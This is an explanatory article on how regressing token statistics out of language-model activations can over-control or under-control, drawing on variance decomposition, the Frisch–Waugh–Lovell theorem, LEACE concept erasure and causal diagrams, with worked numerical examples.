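# Over-control when regressing token statistics out of neural network activations

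## What does it mean to regress token statistics out of activations?

Regressing token statistics out of a neural network's activations means predicting the activations from simple facts about the input text, such as which word is present, and keeping only what the prediction misses. Researchers who study language models do this to separate what a network computes from what is already in its input. Because a network also learns about the words themselves, subtracting the prediction can remove structure the network has learned. Statisticians have long worried about the general form of this error, but few published works focus on it in language models.

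A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, that vector also depends on the tokens that came before, so "bank" has different activations in sentences about loans and rivers. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a property such as sentiment or part of speech from activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat each dictionary entry, or latent, as a candidate feature and look at the text that activates it to work out what it represents.

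Token statistics are simple quantities available from the input without running the network: the token's identity, the n-gram (the run of n tokens) that ends at it, its position in the sequence, or corpus counts for any of these. The control set is the group of statistics a researcher chooses to regress out.

### The operation

Take a sample of token occurrences from a corpus and stack their activations as the rows of a matrix A. Build a second matrix T with a row for each occurrence and a column for each distinct token. Every row of T has a 1 in the column of its own token and 0 everywhere else, which is what "one-hot" means. N-grams and positions take the same kind of code, with a column for each n-gram or each position. Then find the coefficients B that bring TB as close as possible to A:

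B̂ = the B that minimizes ‖A − TB‖² + α‖B‖²

Setting α to zero gives ordinary least squares. A positive α gives ridge regression, which pulls the coefficients toward zero and so steadies the estimates for tokens that occur only a few times. The predictions are Â = TB̂, and the residual is

R = A − Â

This procedure is residualization, and R is what the researcher goes on to probe or decompose.

With a one-hot token code and no penalty, residualization subtracts from each activation the mean activation of its token. The columns of T never overlap, so the regression splits into a separate problem for each token, and the vector with the smallest total squared distance to a set of vectors is their mean. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, describe their own regression on speech sounds as roughly a subtraction of category means. A ridge penalty changes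 only how much of the mean is subtracted. If the model has no separate intercept, the fraction subtracted is n/(n + α) for a token that occurs n times, so half the mean remains for a token that occurs twice when α = 2.

Four invented activations of two tokens can illustrate the unpenalized case. The first coordinate of each activation measures how strongly the network represents finance.

| Token and context | Activation | Token mean | Residual |
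|---|---|---|---|
| "bank", about a loan | (5, 1) | (4, 2) | (1, −1) |
| "bank", about a river | (3, 3) | (4, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| "tree", in a garden | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, −2) |
| "tree", in a family history | (1, 4) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |

The regression preserves the contrast between the loan and the river but removes the difference of 3 on the finance coordinate between the average "bank" and the average "tree". It also moves the riverbank from above both trees on finance (3 against 1) to below them (−1 against 0). We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the lost difference was a fact about the word or something the network had learned about the word. How much of a feature is removed this way depends on how much of its variance lies between tokens rather than within them.

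### Why researchers subtract the input

A probe that detects whether a passage is about finance may rely on a representation of the topic, or it may rely only on individual words such as "bank", "loan" and "interest", which are easy to decode from the activations. High accuracy does not show which one it uses.

Huo and Dunbar faced this ambiguity with HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, two models that learn from recorded speech. Earlier probes could identify words from these models' activations. But a word is also a string of phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language), which the models encode well, so word probes might succeed just by detecting phonemes. Huo and Dunbar regressed the phonemes out and probed what was left. They trace a similar method in text to Toneva and colleagues, who removed each word's context-independent contribution from a language model's vectors before comparing those vectors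 with brain recordings. The motive is much the same for sparse autoencoders. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) estimated that 35 to 45% of the features in one autoencoder for GPT-2 mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

The most striking reason to be suspicious of apparent meaning in activations comes from untrained networks. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input, and that dependence can look like meaning.

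Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how far this goes. They used Pythia, a public family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by Gaussian noise, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
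- the same randomized model, but with the trained embeddings (the table that gives each token its starting vector) and the output matrix left in place;
- the model as it stood at initialization, before any training;
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave every token a fresh random starting vector each time it occurred.

Each autoencoder trained on 100 million tokens of web text. Its dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the activation had dimensions, and 32 entries were active at once. The team sampled 100 latents per autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explain each one from the text that activated it most. To score an explanation, they showed the Llama model passages with certain tokens marked and asked it which markings fitted the explanation. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

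In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Measures of reconstruction quality gave broadly the same ordering, with the randomized models closer to the trained one than to the control. In a subset of the experiments, training on a billion tokens made no qualitative difference. The result is weaker for small models. At 70 million parameters the randomized versions scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as model size increased. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who found that explanation scores did separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

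The control is the most informative part of the design about token statistics. It has trained weights but no stable link between a token and a vector, and its latents are almost impossible to explain. The randomized models have that stable link without any training, and their latents get good explanations. The scores therefore seem to depend mostly on each token having a consistent vector. But the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the control also gives the trained layers a kind of input that was absent from training, which probably disrupts their normal computation too.

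Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a latent at layer 20 of the fully randomized 6.9-billion-parameter model. Its strongest examples all contain the token "Stark", as in Starkville, a firm called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The Llama model's explanation describes nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something, but the latent actually picks out the five letters "Stark".

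A simple statistic did show a difference between trained and randomized models. For each latent, the team computed the entropy of its activation over distinct tokens, which is low when the latent responds to one token and high when it responds to many. This entropy rose with depth in trained models. In randomized models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. Only the trained models had latents that were active across many different tokens and still had a good explanation, a difference that the average score hid.

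Simple linear algebra partly explains why random layers preserve so much. Suppose that a token's starting vector x is a sum of a few directions out of a large set, x = Dz plus a little noise, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z plus transformed noise. This changes the directions but leaves the sparse list z intact, so an autoencoder can find it again. Heap and colleagues also found toy cases in which a small random network made its input look sparser, and they left open which effect matters more in a transformer. They conclude that a high average explanation score is poor evidence that sparse autoencoders have found what trained models learn, but they do not claim that the autoencoders miss it.

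Later work has mostly confirmed the finding and looked for a replacement for the score. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and again got high explanation scores from a randomly initialized model. When they retrained the autoencoder from different random starts, the same latents did not come back on the random model, but many did on the trained model. At layer 7 of the trained model, across 96 training runs, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Reproducibility therefore looks like a better sign of learned structure than a plausible explanation does. However, it does not pick out features that are free of token identity, since the stable latents they describe include some for single words.

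The explanation score may simply be lenient, in which case we can learn little about tokens in particular from the random transformers. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give this some support in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They used a trained transformer but held the autoencoder's dictionary directions close to their random starting values throughout training. This autoencoder scored 0.88 on interpretability, against 0.90 for a normal one. Because the gap is so small, we should not treat the Pythia result as a measurement of how much token information activations carry. Not everything passes, though, since the control with inconsistent token vectors failed.

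*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) places the Pythia experiment in a wider pattern in which probes, attribution maps and causal methods also "explain" random networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. In the paper's demonstration, a probe on a randomly initialized BERT, an older language model, predicts the sentiment of film-review sentences with nontrivial accuracy. It can do this because the average of a random network's activations still varies with the words in the sentence, and words like "terrible" indicate sentiment. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomized network and checking whether the trained one does better.

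That comparison gives a baseline for a score, but someone who wants to study the activations themselves needs corrected activations, which residualization is meant to provide. Activations in random networks can carry token identity without any learning, but it doesn't follow that everything a trained network's activations have in common across occurrences of a token is unlearned. The mean activation of "bank" in a trained model averages vectors produced by trained weights, so it may well include what the model has learned about banks.

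### Over-control and under-control

Over-control happens when regressing out the control set also removes variation that belongs to the learned feature under study. For example, an economist might want to know how much a university degree raises wages, but first subtract everything that job title predicts. Degrees help people get better-paid jobs, so the subtraction removes much of the degree's effect, and the economist may conclude that a degree is worth very little.

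Under-control is the opposite failure, which leaves information about the control set in the residual. Suppose a shop wants to know whether its advertisements sell ice cream, and it corrects for the weather by subtracting a linear effect of temperature. But sales hardly change until 25 degrees and then jump, so sales on the hottest days still look unusually high after the correction. If the shop advertised on those days, it will credit the advertisements with sales that the heat caused.

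Over-control makes a real feature look weak or absent, while under-control makes a token effect look like something deeper. Which error matters more depends on the claim. Huo and Dunbar acknowledge that their method can produce "errors in both directions", but they worried mainly about leftover phoneme information. They wanted to show that word information survives the subtraction, and removing too much would only have made that harder to show. Over-control is a more serious problem for a researcher who reports that a feature vanished, because it could produce that result by itself.

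The same regression can make both errors. In the table above, the subtraction erased the finance difference between "bank" and "tree", which is over-control if the network had learned that difference. Yet the residuals still identify the token perfectly, because the first coordinate is nonzero for "bank" and zero for "tree". No linear probe can use this, because both tokens now have a mean of zero, but a slightly more flexible probe can.

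In the speech experiment, reducing one of the two errors increased the other. Some words consist of a single phoneme, and others are exactly as long as the sequences of two or three phonemes that Huo and Dunbar also regressed out. Regressing out the sounds of these words also removes the words themselves, so Huo and Dunbar excluded such cases when fitting the regression. When they included them, accuracy on the short words dropped substantially. But excluding them left more phoneme information in the residual. A linear probe could still identify the phoneme from the residual about 28% of the time in most of the middle layers, compared with 11.6% for always guessing the most common phoneme. When the short words were included, phoneme accuracy fell below 16% in layers 1 to 10 of both models.

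## How much of a correlated feature does the subtraction take away?

Subtracting token means removes the part of a feature that varies between tokens and keeps the part that varies within them. In the table of "bank" and "tree" activations, the finance coordinate has a variance of 2.75 over the four occurrences. Replacing each value with its token's mean gives a variance of 2.25, which is the variance between the two words. The subtraction therefore removes 82% of the variance in finance.

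The law of total variance gives the general rule. For a feature f and a token t,

Var(f) = Var(E[f | t]) + E[Var(f | t)]

Here Var(E[f | t]) measures how much the feature's average differs from token to token, and E[Var(f | t)] measures how much the feature still varies once we know the token. The between-token share is

η² = Var(E[f | t]) / Var(f)

It is also the highest possible R² when predicting f from the token alone, where R² is the share of a variable's variance that a prediction explains.

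If an activation contains f along some direction, subtracting the token mean replaces f there with f − E[f | t], which has variance (1 − η²)Var(f). The subtraction completely removes a feature that depends only on the token, such as whether the token begins with a capital letter, because η² = 1. It removes none of the variance of a feature whose average is the same for every token, because η² = 0.

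### A worked example

Let f equal 1 when a passage is about finance and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tokens "loan", "bank" and "river" are equally common, and that passages about finance contain 90% of the occurrences of "loan", 50% of "bank" and 10% of "river". These numbers are invented, and the results below follow from them by algebra.

Half of all occurrences have f = 1, so Var(f) = 0.25. The three token averages have a variance of 0.107, and the average variance within a token is 0.143. The between-token share is therefore 0.107/0.25 = 0.427.

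Suppose the network encodes f the same way for every token. For a one-dimensional example, let the activation be a = f + noise, where the noise has variance 0.25 and depends on neither the token nor f. Then f accounts for half the variance of a, and a linear probe that predicts f from a reaches R² = 0.50.

Residualization subtracts 0.9 from every activation of "loan", 0.5 from every activation of "bank" and 0.1 from every activation of "river". This leaves the noise alone, because the noise averages zero on each token, but it cuts the variance of the signal from 0.25 to 0.143. A probe that predicts f from the residual reaches only

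R² = 0.143² / (0.25 × (0.143 + 0.25)) = 0.21

If the noise is Gaussian, a probe that predicts "finance" above the midpoint has 84% accuracy before the subtraction and 69% after.

Part of this loss is simply a weaker signal under the same noise. The rest comes from a change in what the activation measures. In a passage about finance, the noise-free residual is 0.1 for "loan" and 0.9 for "river", although f is 1 in both cases. The residual measures how much more financial the passage is than usual for that word. If we subtract the token averages from the label too, so that the probe predicts f − E[f | t], the score is higher:

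R² = 0.143 / (0.143 + 0.25) = 0.36

That is still below the original 0.50. Yet the network encodes the feature identically for all three tokens, and nothing about that encoding changed.

### Reading the drop

By contrast, suppose an activation b does not depend on context. It equals the token's average value of f plus the same amount of noise, so "loan" always gives about 0.9, whether or not the passage is about finance. A probe on b reaches R² = 0.13, because passages containing "loan" are more likely to be about finance. Residualization leaves only noise, and R² falls to 0.

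| | Raw R² | R² after residualizing the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Activation a, which tracks the passage | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Activation b, which tracks only the word | 0.13 | 0 |

Leaving sampling error aside, a score above zero after the subtraction means that the activation carries information about f that differs between occurrences of the same token, because b could never produce such a score. That information may still be shallow, since it could come from the preceding word.

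The size of the drop is much harder to interpret. The score drops by 0.29 for the activation that tracks the passage and by 0.13 for the one that tracks only the word, so the network that represents finance better has the larger drop. The activation a contains f at full strength, but someone who read the drop as the "merely lexical" part of a probe's score would conclude that more than half of a's score was lexical.

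One might hope to rescue the inference by looking at the proportion lost, which is 58% for a and 100% for b. However, that proportion depends on the feature as well as on the network. If r is the raw R², an activation that encodes f identically for every token, with noise that doesn't depend on the token, should have a residualized score of

R² = (1 − η²)² r / (1 − η² r)

With r = 0.50, the formula gives 0.21 for the η² of the example, 0.03 for η² = 0.8 and 0.002 for η² = 0.95. In the last case over 99% is lost, which would be hard to distinguish from a complete loss in most experiments. A researcher who knows η² can still compare the observed score with the value the formula gives. If the two are close, the drop is not evidence against a uniform encoding of f.

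Real activations will often miss this benchmark, because they also carry other facts about the token. These facts can hide a feature from a probe, and subtracting them can then help. Suppose we add 1 to every activation of "loan" and "river" and subtract 2 from every activation of "bank", to stand for some property of the words that is unrelated to finance. The raw R² falls to 0.10. Residualization removes these offsets completely, so the score after it is 0.21, just as before. The same encoding of finance now seems to get stronger when we control for the token. A change in the score therefore mixes a loss of signal with a loss of clutter, and its size alone doesn't separate them. (With many dimensions a probe may be able to cancel some of the clutter by itself, which would make the gain smaller.)

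### Residualizing one side or both

The scores of 0.21 and 0.36 differ only in whether we residualized the label along with the activation. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, a standard result about least squares, shows which quantities depend on that choice.

Suppose a regression predicts y from controls T and predictors A together. According to the theorem, we get the same coefficients on A if we first regress A on T and then regress y on the residual of A. Ding's *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves this and adds that residualizing A is crucial but residualizing y is not. The residual of A is uncorrelated with T, so the part of y that T can predict adds nothing to the covariance between y and that residual. In the three-token example, the residualized activation has a covariance of 0.143 with both f and f − E[f | t]. Ding's earlier *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states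 the theorem for populations as well as samples, and the population version applies to the example.

| Regression | Slope on the activation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| f on a | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| f on residualized a | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| residualized f on residualized a | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| f on a and token identity together | 0.36 | 0.64 |

All the regressions that account for the token give the same slope, but their R² values differ because they divide the explained variance by different totals. The residualized activation explains a variance of 0.052, which is 21% of the 0.25 in the raw label and 36% of the 0.143 in the residualized one. The raw label's total includes differences between tokens, which the probe cannot explain because the subtraction removed them from the activation. *Linear Model and Extensions* proves that the prediction errors equal those of the full regression only if we residualize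 both the label and the activation.

In the table, token identity alone predicts f with an R² of 0.43, and adding the activation raises this to 0.64. The residualized activation's score against the raw label is exactly this gain of 0.21. The raw probe scored 0.50, so the remaining 0.29 is variance that the activation and the token can each predict. Residualization attributes all of this overlap to the token. The same algebra could instead attribute it to the activation, leaving the token with only the 0.14 that it adds to the activation's prediction.

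Some researchers run the regression in the opposite direction and predict activations from features, to see how strongly a network encodes each one. The feature is then the predictor, so we have to residualize the feature. In the example, regressing a on f gives a slope of 1, which is the true strength of the encoding. The slope is still 1 if we residualize both sides, but it falls to 0.57, which is 1 − η², if we residualize only the activation. A researcher who subtracts token means from the activations and then uses the original feature labels will therefore underestimate how strongly the network encodes the feature.

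A smaller problem is that regressing on residuals can make the standard errors too small. Software that receives only the residuals doesn't correct for the number of coefficients fitted to produce them. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (Ding, 2020) shows that the usual variance estimates from the residual regression and the full regression differ only in this correction. The correction is negligible for most regressions, but a token code has a coefficient for every distinct token. With 100,000 occurrences of 50,000 distinct tokens, the conventional standard error from the residual regression is only about 71% of the one from the full regression.

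The theorem applies to least squares and may not hold exactly for a logistic probe. It is also purely algebraic and makes no assumptions about how the data arose. *Linear Model and Extensions* warns against taking "holding the controls constant" too literally, because the algebra doesn't actually fix their values. The slope of 0.36 describes how f and a vary together within tokens, not what the network would do if someone changed the passage and kept the word.

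### Subtracting a prediction and deleting a direction

Residualization is easy to confuse with concept erasure, a family of methods that make a property unreadable by deleting directions from the activation space. Both can prevent a linear probe from recovering any information about the token, but they can remove very different amounts of other information.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that erasure leaves activations linearly guarded, meaning that no linear predictor of a label beats a constant guess, if and only if it gives every class the same mean activation. The proof that equal means are sufficient starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. For any convex loss, replacing each output with its class average can't increase the expected loss. If the class means are equal, these averages are all the same, so no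 linear predictor can do better than a constant.

Token-mean subtraction meets this condition because it subtracts a token-specific vector from each activation, leaving every token with a mean of zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is fitted to labelled data, but it then applies the same affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) to every activation without using the label. Such a map can make two class means equal only if the matrix sends the difference between them to zero. This also removes everything else along that direction, including variation within a class. Belrose and colleagues show that the matrix must send the whole span of the differences between the class means and the overall mean to zero.

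We can see how much of the feature the subtraction removes in the four activations of "bank" and "tree". The token means are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so they differ only along finance. In the table, we add the overall mean back to the residuals to make them comparable to the original activations.

| Token and context | Activation | Prediction subtracted | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank", about a loan | (5, 1) | (3.5, 1) | (2.7, 1) |
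| "bank", about a river | (3, 3) | (1.5, 3) | (2.3, 3) |
| "tree", in a garden | (1, 0) | (2.5, 0) | (2.9, 0) |
| "tree", in a family history | (1, 4) | (2.5, 4) | (2.1, 4) |

Both corrections give "bank" and "tree" the same mean, (2.5, 2). Subtracting the prediction keeps the full gap of 2 on finance between the loan and the river. LEACE shrinks the gap to 0.4, and what remains comes entirely from the other coordinate. LEACE replaces the finance coordinate with the best linear guess from the other coordinate, which is slightly correlated with it in these four activations. This guess keeps the edited vectors as close as possible to the originals. A plain orthogonal projection would set finance to 2.5 for all four.

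With k classes, LEACE deletes at most k − 1 dimensions, because the class means' deviations from the overall mean sum to zero when weighted by class frequency. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part of speech from BERT, with 18 tags, it removed 17 dimensions. They compared it with iterative nullspace projection, an older method that repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the directions it uses. After 20 rounds, that method had removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

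*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) had already explained why the older, iterative method deletes more directions than necessary. When the coordinates of the activations are correlated with each other, the direction that best predicts a label generally differs from the direction of the label's covariance with the activations. For a regression with a single numerical label, deleting the covariance direction once is enough, but the iterative method deletes the predictor's direction first and then has to delete more. The paper recommends deleting as few directions as are needed to remove the label.

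Exact linear erasure of token identity can remove every dimension of the activations. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens but only 768 activation coordinates, so we'd expect the token means to differ in every direction. If they do, the only affine map that makes all the means equal sends every activation to the same point, which would erase the context, the topic and everything else along with the token. This follows from the theorem, and Belrose and colleagues don't report measuring it. The same thing happens in the three-token example, because its activation has only one dimension and the token means differ along it. Residualization left an R² of 0.21 there, while LEACE would leave 0.

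A researcher could delete only the directions along which the token means differ most. Spectral attribute removal, another erasure method, lets the researcher choose how many directions to delete. But linear guardedness then fails, because some of the differences between tokens remain. The researcher could also use coarser labels than token identity. Erasing part of speech, for example, removes only 17 dimensions.

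But even a few dimensions can matter a great deal. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from the input to every layer of several language models, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's loss on text prediction rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting the same number of random directions had no visible effect, so the model relies heavily on the directions that separate the class means. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models use part of speech. That seems right, but part of speech may not account for the whole increase. Spectral attribute removal with the full set of directions deletes the same kind of span, and it raised the loss to 3.24. They attribute the difference to collateral damage and say that using this method alone would have led them to exaggerate the role of part of speech.

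The choice between the two methods matters here because the language model is frozen and can't adjust to the edit. It matters much less when researchers train a new probe after the edit. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, a method that protects a chosen task, but also proves that projections which delete the same span give identical predictions after an unregularized refit.

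The loss can be small when a label has few classes and overlaps only partly with the property of interest. Belrose and colleagues also removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession, which is correlated with gender. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and refitting the classifier raised it to 78.1%. Gender had two values in this dataset, so the method deleted a single direction. One should not expect such a small loss from a control set with tens of thousands of tokens.

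### The least distorting correction

A researcher who studies token statistics always knows the token, so there is no need to restrict the correction to a map that ignores it. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a post from the research group behind the original method, derives the best correction for this case. Among all vectors that have zero covariance with the label, it finds the ones closest on average to the original activations:

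X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z])

The oracle version of LEACE replaces the activation X with X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z]), where Z is the label, Σ_XZ is the covariance between X and Z, and Σ_ZZ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the label's covariance matrix. The result is the residual from an ordinary least-squares regression of X on Z, plus a constant that preserves the overall mean. When Z is a one-hot token code, the formula subtracts the token's mean and adds the overall mean. Unpenalized residualization is therefore the same as oracle LEACE, up to a constant shift.

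The proof treats each coordinate of the activation separately. We can think of random variables with mean zero as vectors, with covariance as their inner product. A variable is then uncorrelated with the label if it is at right angles to every component of the label. The closest such variable to a coordinate is the coordinate's perpendicular projection onto the space of these variables, which is the residual from a least-squares regression on the label.

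Subtracting the prediction also changes the four activations the least. It moves every "bank" down by 1.5 on finance and every "tree" up by 1.5, a mean squared change of 2.25, compared with 2.65 for LEACE and 2.75 for the orthogonal projection. The oracle version also avoids the rank problem, because it never deletes a direction. It shifts all of a token's activations by the same amount, so their positions relative to each other stay the same, however many tokens there are. The drawback is that the edit depends on the label, and EleutherAI warns that this can make the label easier to recover by nonlinear means.

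This result is a good reason to prefer subtraction to projection when the control set is token identity, but it doesn't rule out over-control. "Least distorting" means only that the result stays closest to the original activations, among corrections that leave no linear trace of the token. Leaving no linear trace requires the average activations for "loan" and "river" to be equal. If the network has learned that loans have more to do with finance than rivers do, and stores this as a difference between those averages, every such correction must remove that difference, including the least distorting one.

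## When is a token statistic a confounder, and when is it part of what is being studied?

A token statistic is a confounder when it makes an activation and a label correlate for reasons unrelated to the claim under test. It is part of what is being studied when the feature affects the activation through the choice of words, or when the network learned the feature as a fact about words. We can't tell from the activations and labels alone why the average activations for, say, "loan" and "river" differ, so we have to choose controls based on assumptions about what causes what.

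### Causal diagrams

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses these diagrams to sort control variables into good, neutral and bad. To estimate the effect of X on Y, we have to leave open the paths that follow the arrows from X to Y and block every other path that links them. Whether it helps to control for a third variable Z therefore depends on where Z is in the diagram.

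Z is a confounder if it causes both X and Y (X ← Z → Y). Older people have more grey hair and more heart attacks, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. Comparing people of the same age removes the association.

If X affects Y through Z (X → Z → Y), Z is a mediator. Exercise lowers weight, and lower weight reduces blood pressure, so comparing only people of equal weight hides part of the benefit of exercise. Cinelli and colleagues call this overcontrol bias. Controlling for something the mediator causes, such as trouser size, partially controls for the mediator and so produces a weaker form of the same bias.

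If X and Y both cause Z (X → Z ← Y), then Z is a collider, and controlling for it creates an association between X and Y. Suppose a college admits exactly those applicants who have high grades or are good at sport, and the two are unrelated among applicants. Every admitted student with low grades must be good at sport, so grades and sporting ability are negatively related among admitted students.

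A token can be a collider because writers choose words for more than one reason. Suppose half the passages in a corpus are about medicine and half contain slang, independently of each other. Writers use "sick" in passages that are about medicine, contain slang, or both, and another word in the rest. Among occurrences of "sick", every passage without slang is about medicine, but only half of the passages with slang are. An activation that encodes only slang can therefore predict the topic once we control for the token, although it couldn't before.

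Controlling for a variable that affects only X can also increase bias. Suppose that motivated students attend more tutoring and get better exam results, while the tutoring itself has no effect. Students who live near the tutor also attend more. Let attendance equal motivation plus nearness, and let the exam result equal motivation, where motivation and nearness are independent and have the same variance. Regressing results on attendance gives a slope of 0.5, although the true effect is 0. Controlling for nearness doubles the slope to 1, because the remaining differences in attendance all come from motivation. Cinelli and colleagues call this bias amplification.

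Residualization can also raise a probe's score by removing unrelated information about the token. If the score comes from leftover information about the preceding word, a researcher may mistake the increase for evidence of a deeper feature.

### Overadjustment

The standard definition of over-control comes from epidemiology. Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009), in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*, define overadjustment bias as control for an intermediate variable, or for a descending proxy of one, on a causal path from exposure to outcome. A descending proxy is something that the intermediate variable causes, like trouser size in the example of exercise. They distinguish this from unnecessary adjustment, which leaves the bias unchanged and affects only the precision of the estimate. Collecting more data improves precision but doesn't reduce overadjustment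 bias. (Usage still varies, and a later article, *Revisiting Overadjustment Bias*, proposes a unified definition with four types.)

Schisterman and colleagues' main example uses records of about 10 million births in the United States. Babies whose mothers smoked were 2.49 times as likely to die in their first 28 days as other babies. Adjusting for birth weight lowered the ratio to 2.03. Schisterman and colleagues assume that smoking impairs fetal development, which both lowers birth weight and raises mortality. If so, birth weight is a descending proxy for impaired development, and adjusting for it hides some of the harm from smoking. But the same drop could also occur if birth weight were a confounder, in which case adjusting for it would remove bias.

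They also calculate how much of an effect is removed by controlling for a proxy in a linear model. Suppose the exposure affects the outcome only through a hidden intermediate variable U, and we control for a proxy M = βU + noise. If the random parts of U and M each have a variance of 1, the estimated effect is the true effect divided by 1 + β². Controlling for the proxy therefore removes half of the effect when β = 1 and 80% when β = 2.

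A token's frequency in a corpus depends on which token it is, so frequency is a descending proxy for the token, and controlling for frequency alone partially controls for token identity. By contrast, controlling for a cause of the intermediate variable, here the token, does not produce over-control bias. For example, a newspaper's style guide might make writers prefer "loan" to "advance" whatever the story is about. Controlling for the newspaper's style would leave the effect of topic on the activation intact.

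### Two diagrams for one token

The same token can be a confounder in one causal diagram and a mediator in another. First, suppose an annotator reads a passage and labels whether it is about finance. The token affects both the activation and the label, as does the rest of the passage. Neither the activation nor the label affects the other, so any association between them comes from the text. The token is a confounder because it is a common cause of both, and controlling for it leaves the association that comes from the other words.

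Now suppose the label stands for the topic the writer had in mind before choosing any words. The topic affects the token, which affects the activation. The topic also affects the activation through the other words. The token is now a mediator. If we regress the activation on the topic and the token together, we estimate a direct effect, the part of the topic's influence that bypasses this token. Because a network computes its activations from the text, all of the topic's influence passes through at least one word.

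In the three-token example, activation b, which depends only on the word, is 0.43 higher on average in passages about finance than in other passages, and the difference falls to 0 when we control for the token. Whether we should control for it depends on the token's causal role, even though the data and the regression are the same in either case. If the token is a common cause, the 0.43 is an association produced by a single word, and we were right to remove it. If the token is a mediator, the 0.43 is the total effect of writing about finance, and we have removed all of it.

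*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) includes a diagram of this kind for grammatical gender and number in Spanish. The writer's meaning causes the lemma (the dictionary form of a word) and the grammatical features. These together cause the word forms in the sentence, which in turn cause the network's representation. The lemma can also determine the gender, as with *puente* ("bridge"), which is always masculine.

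Amini and colleagues draw a diagram in which the lemma and the surrounding context confound the relation between a noun's gender and its representation, and they prove that controlling for both is enough to estimate the effect of gender. The word form, however, is a mediator, because gender affects the representation only by changing the noun and the words that agree with it. For example, a male programmer is a *programador* and a female one is a *programadora*.

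Controlling for the lemma is therefore legitimate, while controlling for the word form is over-control, although people might casually call either one controlling for "the word". If the tokenizer keeps *programador* and *programadora* whole, a one-hot code gives them separate columns. Subtracting each form's mean vector would then remove the entire average difference that gender makes to the noun's vector. This follows from the diagram; Amini and colleagues did not run such a regression.

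A token of this kind carries the lemma, which we want to control for, and the gender, which we don't. Groenwold, Palmer and Tilling (2021), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, describe a similar dilemma for variables measured after an exposure. Adjusting for such a variable can introduce bias if the exposure caused it, but also removes some bias if hidden confounders caused it too.

Amini and colleagues avoided the dilemma by changing the text. Their algorithm switched a noun's gender along with everything that agreed with it, so that *el programador talentoso* became *la programadora talentosa*. They tested probes that predicted the noun's gender from a vector summarizing the whole sentence. These were over 90% accurate on the original sentences but around 60% accurate on a test set that included the altered ones. Much of the probes' accuracy on the original sentences apparently came from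 context that tends to accompany one gender, so confounding is a concern here. The size of the drop is less certain, because a Spanish speaker who checked 100 altered sentences found that only 73% were correct.

The method works only for nouns that can take either gender, a requirement known in causal inference as positivity. For example, no one can change the gender of *puente* and keep the lemma. The corresponding case for residualization is a feature with η² = 1, which never varies within a token.

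### Removing too much of a true confounder

Residualization can remove too much even when the token is a confounder. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) studies prediction tasks in which the label causes the inputs. For example, a disease changes a brain scan, and age affects both the disease and the scan. Researchers often regress the scans on age and use the residuals to predict the disease.

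With one confounder and standardized variables, the covariance between the residualized input and the label is γ(1 − ρ²), where γ is the label's own effect on the input and ρ is the correlation between the label and the confounder. If the disease and age have a correlation of 0.7, the residuals keep about half of the covariance that the disease itself produced. The rest is lost because the regression on age alone attributes to age some of the changes that the disease caused in older people. Similarly, in the three-token example, the slope was multiplied by 1 − η² when we residualized only the activation.

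Chaibub Neto's alternative is to regress the inputs on the confounder and the label together, then subtract only the confounder's part. Subtracting token means gave an R² of 0.21 on the version of activation a that has unrelated offsets for each word. In a large sample, regressing that version on both f and the token would recover the offsets exactly, and subtracting only the offsets would give an R² of 0.50, the same as before we added them.

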